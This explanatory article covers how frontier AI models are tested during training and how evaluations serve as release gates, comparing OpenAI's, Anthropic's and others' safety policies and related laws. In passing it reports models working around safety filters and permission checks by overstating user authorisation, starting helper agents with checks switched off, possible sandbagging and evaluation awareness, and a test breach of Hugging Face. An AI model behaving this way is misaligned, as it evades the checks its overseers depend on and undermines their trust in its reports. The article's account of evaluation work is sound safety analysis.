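# Safety evaluation during training and the decision to release an AI model

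## How a model is trained, tested and released

Safety evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain it. The models tested are mostly large language models, which take in and produce text and increasingly use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), build the most capable models and also do most of the testing.

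Safety checks traditionally came shortly before launch. Developers now also test throughout development, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI uses the results to plan both further training and launches, according to its *How we think about safety and alignment*. As a result, the model often changes while testers are still evaluating it.

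### From pre-training to internal use

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through the usual stages. A language model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Training adjusts these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights slightly. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so its training did not start from an older model's weights.

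After pre-training, a model can continue a text, but it answers questions unreliably and does not consistently decline harmful ones. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, turns it into something like an assistant. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI uses RL to teach its models to reason at length before they answer. RL also shapes how a model behaves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tried to improve Astra's behaviour through changes ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading in RL.

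During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, or snapshots in Anthropic's terminology. Because a checkpoint can run on separate computers, one team can spend a week testing it while another continues training from it. Strictly, the test results apply only to the checkpoint tested. Testing a checkpoint from pre-training can already reveal some of what the model knows, though it follows instructions poorly. Checkpoints from later stages reveal more about how the model acts.

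Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It then bases its final judgement on both the release candidate, which is the checkpoint it intends to ship unless testing turns up a reason not to, and the trend that led up to it. The blogger thezvi quotes a smaller example from an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. To check whether that model had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic sampled 1,000 test transcripts from a pool that included two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one.

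Before customers see a model, the developer's own staff usually use it to write code and run experiments, a stage called internal deployment. For Astra, OpenAI introduced "blocking" tests of the model's behaviour, which had to be completed before staff could use it. After a period of restricted use, OpenAI made Astra more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Automated monitors read the full record of the model's tool-using work and page people who can stop it. OpenAI followed a similar order with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before widening staff use in its coding tool, Codex, the company evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built a central system that can halt the model's tasks.

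Internal use also provides evidence, some of which would be hard to reproduce in a test. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, and a few in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic interpreted them as attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue an aim of the model's own.

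### What a safety evaluation measures

Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what the model can do if it tries. For example, Anthropic gives its models two long virology tasks, developed with outside specialists, in which the model must design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one task and 0.87 on the other. Both tasks test work on paper, and it is a large step from a good design to a working pathogen. Anthropic raises a similar doubt about another test, in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but the company suspects that the grading does not track whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to retire the test.

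Other evaluations measure propensity, or what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own internal use and counted how often the model was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what its developer or user intended. Astra received roughly half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on similar work, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Six days after release, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to say more plainly that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

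The remaining kind of evaluation tests whether the model's safeguards work. A safeguard is anything that reduces the risk from the model's abilities, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, or restricting who may use it. The standard test is an attempted jailbreak, a prompt written to get harmful help from a model that would normally decline. OpenAI tried a fixed set of these prompts on Astra, half of which came from an attacking model whose prompts were not used in Astra's training. It then let adaptive attackers probe the model over many turns. If the attackers were allowed *n* attempts, Astra passed only if it withstood all *n*.

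The severity matters because small failure rates add up. If attacks are independent, a model that withstands each one with probability 0.99 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of withstanding a hundred in a row. Real attackers learn from each failure, so the true chance is probably lower. However, OpenAI ran these tests on the bare model, without the classifiers that surround it in its products, so they measure only one of several layers of defence.

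The three kinds of evidence should be kept separate, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate. Anthropic releases the same model weights under both names. Fable is available to general users with extra safeguards in biology and computer security, while Mythos is available to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed. A capability result for Mythos therefore also applies to the model underlying Fable, but a safeguard result for Fable is not evidence of what a vetted user could extract from Mythos.

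### Elicitation, thresholds and the system card

A low score on a capability test can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which means giving the model good prompts, suitable tools, time to reason or even extra training. Refusals are the most obvious obstacle, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses will score badly on a virology test even if it could answer the questions. Developers therefore keep a version without the refusal training, called a helpful-only model.

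Refusals could lower the scores on several of Mythos 5.1's biology and chemistry tests, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The experts who probed the model for weapons-related help also generally used such a snapshot, with web search and research tools. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes the effect on its conclusions was insignificant. The company took a simpler precaution with Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the company ran the automated weapons-related tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and published the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum ability. Both methods give a better estimate of ability, but part of the evidence then comes from a checkpoint that customers will never use.

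Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for its skill in finding and exploiting unknown security flaws.

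Thresholds are seldom defined by a test score. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1, concerns whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon of a known type. The virology scores above 0.80 support the view that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed it. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident of this, but applies the matching protections anyway. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model can stand in for the rare specialists whom a team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold. Much of its case rests on qualitative observations of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch, which two competent people could weigh differently.

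The developer publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic issues one with each major release and separately publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. A card can change after launch. OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in September 2026, once to correct results on a set of health questions that it had run with the wrong settings. When OpenAI updated two smaller models already on the market, it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The same product name can therefore refer to a later checkpoint than the one described in the first card.

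### Forms of release

A developer releases a model in steps that widen access to it, and may stop at any step or take several at once. The steps differ in how much the developer can undo afterwards.

| Form of release | What the developer can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Access, at once | Actions the model has already taken |
| Selected partners | Access, by closing a few accounts | What the partners have learned or built |
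| Paid access | Access, or the version on offer; it can also tighten safeguards | Answers already given, and copies of them |
| Public access | The same, with more people affected | The same, on a larger scale |
| Downloadable weights | Only its own support and future versions | Every copy, and every altered version of a copy |

In the first four forms, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or supervises, so it can correct a mistake by changing the service. It can also vary what different users get. GPT-6.2 Astra reached subscribers on several ChatGPT plans at launch, and software makers could pay by volume of text to use it in their own applications through an interface. At the same time, OpenAI tightened the default limits on help with riskier security work. The title of Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) indicates that OpenAI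 combined a broad release of the first Astra with restricted access to its strongest security functions. Even so, switching off a hosted model does not affect imitations that other developers have made by training their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2.

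Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies, even if later tests reveal a problem. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can fine-tune it, which may remove the refusal training. OpenAI therefore holds that developers considering sharing weights should take into account how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. A developer that withholds a model can still release it later. OpenAI, for example, at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over concern about malicious uses.

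Staff use and testing can cause harm even though access is easy to cut. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others, during what eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* describes as a controlled security test. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. It believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach, which is some reassurance about use by customers, where the safeguards are on, but not about tests that switch them off.

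### When testing and training overlap

On 7 August 2026, four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests in the previous few days, it could not rule out that the model, still in development, had Critical ability in computer security. It said that some training and testing of Astra already met the stricter security rules and continued, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until they did. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller training runs and safety tests went ahead.

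One set of results, on an unfinished model, therefore had a different consequence for each activity. A reassuring result is also hard to act on. It might justify another week of training, use by staff, or sale to the public, and these steps require different amounts of confidence because they expose different people to risk and could cause different irreversible harms. The model also keeps changing after it is tested. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so a model does not always become more capable between testing and release. This raises the question of what a test result entitles a developer to do next when testing and training overlap.

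## What makes an evaluation a gate

An evaluation is a gate only if the developer must wait for its result before taking some step, and someone can refuse that step when the result is bad. The same score can hold back a launch, trigger more testing, or just appear in a system card on launch day, depending on which consequences the developer attached to it beforehand.

### Four conditions

A gate needs a criterion that the developer states before the results arrive, a step that cannot begin until they do, a person or body able to block that step, and a stated consequence if the model fails. A developer can weaken any one of these and still appear to have a gate.

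The criterion has to be set before anyone sees the result, because people who have seen it can usually find a standard that it meets. The criterion need not be a test score. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "indicative thresholds" for the company's automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The company then weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, to decide whether the model has reached that level.

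Anthropic moved further away from fixed scores in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. That reasoning is fair, but outsiders cannot check whether an argument was good enough as easily as they can check whether a score exceeded a number.

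A criterion also needs a rule for unclear results. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under the opposite default, a model would pass after an inconclusive test, so a developer would benefit from testing badly.

The easiest way to tell whether an evaluation is a gate is to check whether the developer postpones the launch when the evidence is late. If the launch goes ahead on schedule and the testers get whatever time is left, the evaluation is not a gate, however good the tests are.

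Whether an evaluation works as a gate also depends on who can refuse to release the model. If a safety team advises and the chief executive decides, the decision belongs to someone who also answers for the company's revenue and its position against rivals. The chief executive can still refuse, but doing so puts both at risk.

Finally, the developer has to state what it will do if the model fails. The response could be a halt, a narrower release, or stronger safeguards followed by a new test. A promise to consider the matter is not enough, because it leaves the decision to the moment when the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

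### Milestones, triggers, monitors and reports

Much of what developers publish about safety testing looks like a gate but lacks one of these conditions. One example comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. In February 2026, the company set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal had a criterion, a deadline and a public account of the outcome. But it was a milestone rather than a gate, because Anthropic named no launch or training run that would wait if it missed the date.

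A trigger starts an evaluation without stopping the work under way. Governments have mostly used the amount of computation in a training run as the trigger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ calculations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Computation is a rough substitute for what a model can do, but regulators can know it in advance, whereas they often learn a model's capabilities only after training or even after release. Companies use triggers too. OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to an existing model if, for example, OpenAI decides to let customers fine-tune it.

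A developer can change what an evaluation result triggers. Anthropic once treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards. Since October 2024, reaching that threshold has instead led to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. Anthropic may well be right, but a positive result now has a much weaker effect.

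A monitor may be able to stop a task within seconds, but it starts watching only after someone has decided to use the model. OpenAI thinks the best way to address influence campaigns and other harmful manipulation may be to monitor how people use a model after release. It is still working out how to assess this risk, so a model could pass every pre-release test OpenAI has for other dangers without the company having measured this one.

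Published reports can restrain a developer, since developers dislike publishing bad news about their products, but they need not delay anything. Anthropic issues its Risk Reports every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from research automation or the model's own misconduct than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The deadline does not require staff to stop using the model in the meantime.

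### Continuous evidence, one decision

An evaluation can act as a gate even if it runs while training continues. A developer can gather evidence over months as its engineers keep changing the model, as long as it decides on a particular step at a single point and doesn't take that step before then. This process is concurrent because testing overlaps with training, and gated because the step has to wait for a decision based on the evidence.

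OpenAI, for example, may assess a model's risks at any time during development. If a model looks likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding. Before release, staff run automated tests and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, reviews the report and can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. Training, testing and work on safeguards overlap, but OpenAI does not release the model until this review is done.

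One model can also face several gates. The blocking tests that OpenAI introduced for Astra held back its use by staff, while a later decision concerned public release. A refusal at one gate need not stop other work, so a developer can keep running the experiments it needs to fix a problem. But a strict gate in the wrong place gives little protection. A gate that holds only the public release comes too late if the danger is that somebody steals the model's weights or that the model attacks the developer's own systems.

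### OpenAI's two levels

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, computer security, and self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones.

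For High, the operative clause rules out deployment "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". What has to wait depends on the area, however:

- In biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company.
- In computer security, it requires those and also safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use by staff.
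- In self-improvement, the specific guidelines for High ask only for security controls, such as protection of the weights.

A model reaches the High level in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI treats this level as an early warning that it should be investing in security, and applies a stricter rule at the next level.

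The instruction at the Critical level is the same in all three areas. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Development can then resume under the safeguards that the framework requires for any Critical model.

This is the strongest clause in the framework, but it halts development only until OpenAI has written a standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains. In April 2025 the company had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one, so the clause was partly a placeholder for rules it had yet to write. Once those rules existed, OpenAI could continue developing a Critical model under conditions that nobody outside the company had seen when it made the promise.

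OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, has the power to refuse deployment. The Safety Advisory Group reads a second document, the Safeguards Report, and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate. But the leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and can accept or reject their advice. It can also decide without them, and OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework does not require the board's approval before launch.

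OpenAI also reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is weak on its own, since even poor safeguards could be more protective than those of a very careless rival. The main constraint is therefore the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

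### Anthropic's pause commitment

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy of this kind. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each requiring certain safeguards before models reached a given degree of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. By May 2025 the promise was more direct. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable.

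On paper this was a gate on both training and release, with a clear consequence. But it always had an exception, which Williams and Freund show growing over time in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied more widely, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the main promise as binding.

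Anthropic removed the promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its recommendations for the industry include much of what the old policy had required at higher levels of danger, such as security that could stop a state from stealing the weights. Anthropic aims to promote these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

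#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so a careful company that stopped alone might achieve little. Anthropic writes in its new policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

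Another reason is that the old policy could distort the evidence. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company an incentive not to make the finding, and so to understate the danger. The same argument applies to any gate that a developer operates for itself, and the incentive grows with the burden a result would impose.

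Dropping the consequence removes that pressure, but it also makes the result matter less. Another remedy would be to let someone else judge the evidence. Anthropic recommends this, and thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

#### What still holds a step

Some conditional gates remain for models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to roughly double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to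 achieve this", but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If instead all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its protections match theirs.

Once they apply, both commitments meet all four conditions. Knowing when they apply is difficult because Anthropic must judge its rivals' unreleased models and private precautions. It admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

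Outside these cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added this statement in April 2026, among changes it described as mostly clarifications, and has since acted on it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed a release in November and might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". But outsiders cannot tell from this condition what would satisfy the company.

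The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report. The trust can also demand an outside review of the report. Requiring further approval in this case is sensible, since almost anyone could use rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead.

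Anthropic also updated the policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those updates revised a capability threshold. In July, for instance, it decided that the research threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up the work but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic records and explains each revision, and the board must approve it. Even so, a threshold that a company redefines as its models approach it offers less assurance than one it fixed years earlier.

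#### The critics' replies

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have credibly signaled that the danger was serious. Admitting to a high risk in a report and then justifying going ahead would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the added transparency.

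They changed their minds because there was no better option. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have put it behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, which they preferred, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still wanted more from Anthropic, including a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. That gate would have been easy to set up and would not have committed the company to stopping.

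thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it was right to admit the change but is much less forgiving about what came before. In his view Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and so made it harder for anyone to trust the company or for developers and governments to coordinate. This objection stands even if every argument for version 3 is correct. People outside a company benefit from a gate only if they can expect it to be there when a model fails, and a gate that the company can remove by revising a document depends on its continued willingness to be bound.

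### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, bases its Frontier Safety Framework on capability thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. In December 2025, METR compared version 3.0 of the framework with the other companies' policies and found three groups of levels: misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment. A model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because this criterion depends on consequences in the world, a test can only provide evidence about whether a model meets it.

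METR lists nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind is one of six companies on both lists. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, and Cohere has neither. Anthropic's entry is based on its policy from before February 2026, so it overstates what the company now promises.

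The wording of the policies in these counts varies a good deal. Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the danger. Amazon commits its development team to applying appropriate safeguards after a model crosses a threshold. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves open whether it will use the test at all. The number of policies with some condition for halting is therefore a poor guide to how many developers would halt.

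### Legal duties before release

Legislators have borrowed heavily from these company policies. Williams and Freund say that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act built on them. This helps explain why the laws so often require a developer to write down its own rules.

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds itself, but it must then comply with what it has written. A company that commits not to release a model above a certain threshold would break the law by releasing one, while a company that commits only to assess its models is bound only to assess them. The law can therefore make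 a voluntary gate legally binding, which also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal commitments in separate documents from their main safety policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework. OpenAI does so in its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary for the EU's code of practice. This document overlaps with OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, and its highest cybersecurity tier repeats that policy's Critical definition almost word for word. The legal framework covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, but it has no equivalent of the instruction to halt development at Critical.

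The EU's code of practice sets out what the AI Act requires of developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, broadly those large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". Without this requirement, a developer could use a set of tiers that its model had already passed, and no later evaluation result could trigger a new response.

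OpenAI's account of how it applies the code and SB 53 contains a clear release gate. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" that reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI makes the release decision itself. It tests the model before deployment and documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could undermine that conclusion. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may also approve further development and internal use, but it is less clear about what happens to those activities when the risk is too high.

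Belfield proposed "release gate regulation", under which a regulator would authorise the deployment of potentially high-risk models on the basis of independent tests. These tests could take place during or after training. If they did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. An earlier gate could require a regulator to approve the developer's risk assessment before training began, much as regulators approve rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Governments could enforce the scheme by denying uncooperative companies the large numbers of advanced chips they need.

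This would answer the objection that developers evaluate their own models, but regulators would need to be able to assess the evidence as well as developers can. Support for some outside authority has since come from inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and he proposes principles for legislation.

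### The gates side by side

| Instrument | Step it holds | Criterion | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Release; in computer security, also large-scale staff use | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse | No deployment until the safeguards are adequate |
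| OpenAI, Critical level | Further development as well as release | OpenAI has specified safeguards to a Critical standard, and they sufficiently minimise the risk | The same | Development halts until the standard exists; safeguards must then be adequate |
| Anthropic, highly capable model and a clear lead | Development and deployment | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
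| Anthropic, highly capable model and careful rivals | Development and deployment | Protection at least equal to that of those rivals | The same | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Anthropic, other cases | None fixed in advance | Overall judgement of risks and benefits | The same; the board and trust must approve the Risk Report if rivals' risks are central to the case | Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |
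| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, as METR describes it | Deployment and development | Adequate safeguards for a model at a Critical Capability Level | The company | Conditions for halting either step |
| EU code of practice and SB 53, as OpenAI applies them | Release | Remaining risk within acceptable levels | OpenAI | No deployment without further safeguards |
| SB 53, duty to publish thresholds | Whatever the developer's own framework holds | Thresholds that the developer defines | The developer | Breaking the framework also breaks the law |
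| Belfield's proposal, not law | Release, and possibly the training run | Independent evidence of acceptable safety | A regulator | More tests, stronger safeguards or further training |

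## Testing a model that is still being trained

A safety requirement for release applies to the model that customers will receive, but much of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints. The developer therefore infers that the released model will be below the capability threshold because an earlier checkpoint was.

The inference holds only if the developer adds little dangerous ability after the test, the testers brought out nearly all the ability that the checkpoint had, and the system that customers use matches the one that was tested.

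### Ability added after the test

How much a model improves after a test depends on what training remains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, writes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that testers may learn little from running a benchmark on an early model before fine-tuning. A short round of fine-tuning could raise the model's score on a virology test without teaching it any virology. Developers can instead measure how well the model predicts scientific text throughout training, but this is better evidence of what it knows than of what it can do.

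Gains on long tasks are especially hard to predict. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps. At 80% per step, it completes about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), and at 90% it completes about 35%. A test of single steps would show only a modest improvement, even though the model had become about three times as likely to finish the task.

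Later training can also weaken an ability. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on weapons tests and others on computer security or autonomous work. A developer therefore cannot assume that its last snapshot is the most capable in every area.

Behaviour can shift even more than ability. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a test with questions about people where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. o1-preview, the first model in the o1 series, answered correctly 63% of the time, and its successor, o1, did so 96% of the time. A result for one model would have been a poor guide to the other, which is a good reason not to carry over results about bias, honesty or refusals without at least a quick repeat of the test.

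### Ability the testers missed

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and what a determined user could get from it. Testing an unfinished checkpoint tends to widen the gap, because testers have had little time to learn which prompts and tools suit it, while users of the released model may have months. Users can also improve the model's performance without changing its weights by building better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, plan and retry.

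Biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how uncertain the gap can be. By thezvi's account, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside group, found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. These groups measured different skills, which may explain most of the disagreement. thezvi instead favours the explanation that the model sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. The evidence for this is indirect, though OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

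Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be the hardest part of the gap to estimate. Anthropic reviewed 1,000 test transcripts from Opus 4.6 for signs of it. As thezvi explains, Anthropic assumes only that a model planning to sandbag would probably reveal the plan in its visible reasoning at least some of the time. He doubts that this will stay true of more capable models. If it doesn't, testers will have no good way to put an upper limit on the gap.

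### The tested model and the released system

Customers use a system made up of the weights, standing instructions called a system prompt, tools, classifiers and sometimes a second model that takes over risky requests. Changing any of these can make a test result out of date. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat application's system prompt than with no system prompt, which is how the model is sold to software makers.

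SecureBio found a more serious difference when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received several variants with the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. One test involved requests for help evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, although earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused under the same conditions.

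SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026. On 6 November it received updated configurations, and OpenAI's new variant refused every request on the task. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection and customers probably would not have noticed it. The refusal result was out of date within about a week, but the capability results still applied because the underlying checkpoint was the same.

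### Testing the candidate or leaving a buffer

A developer has two main ways to deal with these premises. One is to test the release candidate itself, which removes the need to forecast later gains as long as the developer does not change the model afterwards. The testers still need good elicitation and need to test the model with the safeguards and tools that customers will have.

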